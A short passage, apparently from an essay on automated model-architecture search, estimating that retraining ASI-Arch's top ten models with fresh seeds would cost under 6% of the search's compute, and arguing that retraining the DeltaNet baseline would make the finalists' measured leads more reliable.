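The same check would be practical in much larger searches. ASI-Arch spent about 10,000 GPU hours on its 1,773 small models, or about 5.6 hours each. Retraining the top ten with ten fresh seeds each would take about 560 hours, less than 6% of that stage's compute. Each run takes far more compute at 1.3 billion weights, but training only DeltaNet two more times would have made all five finalists' leads more reliable, because each lead is measured against DeltaNet.
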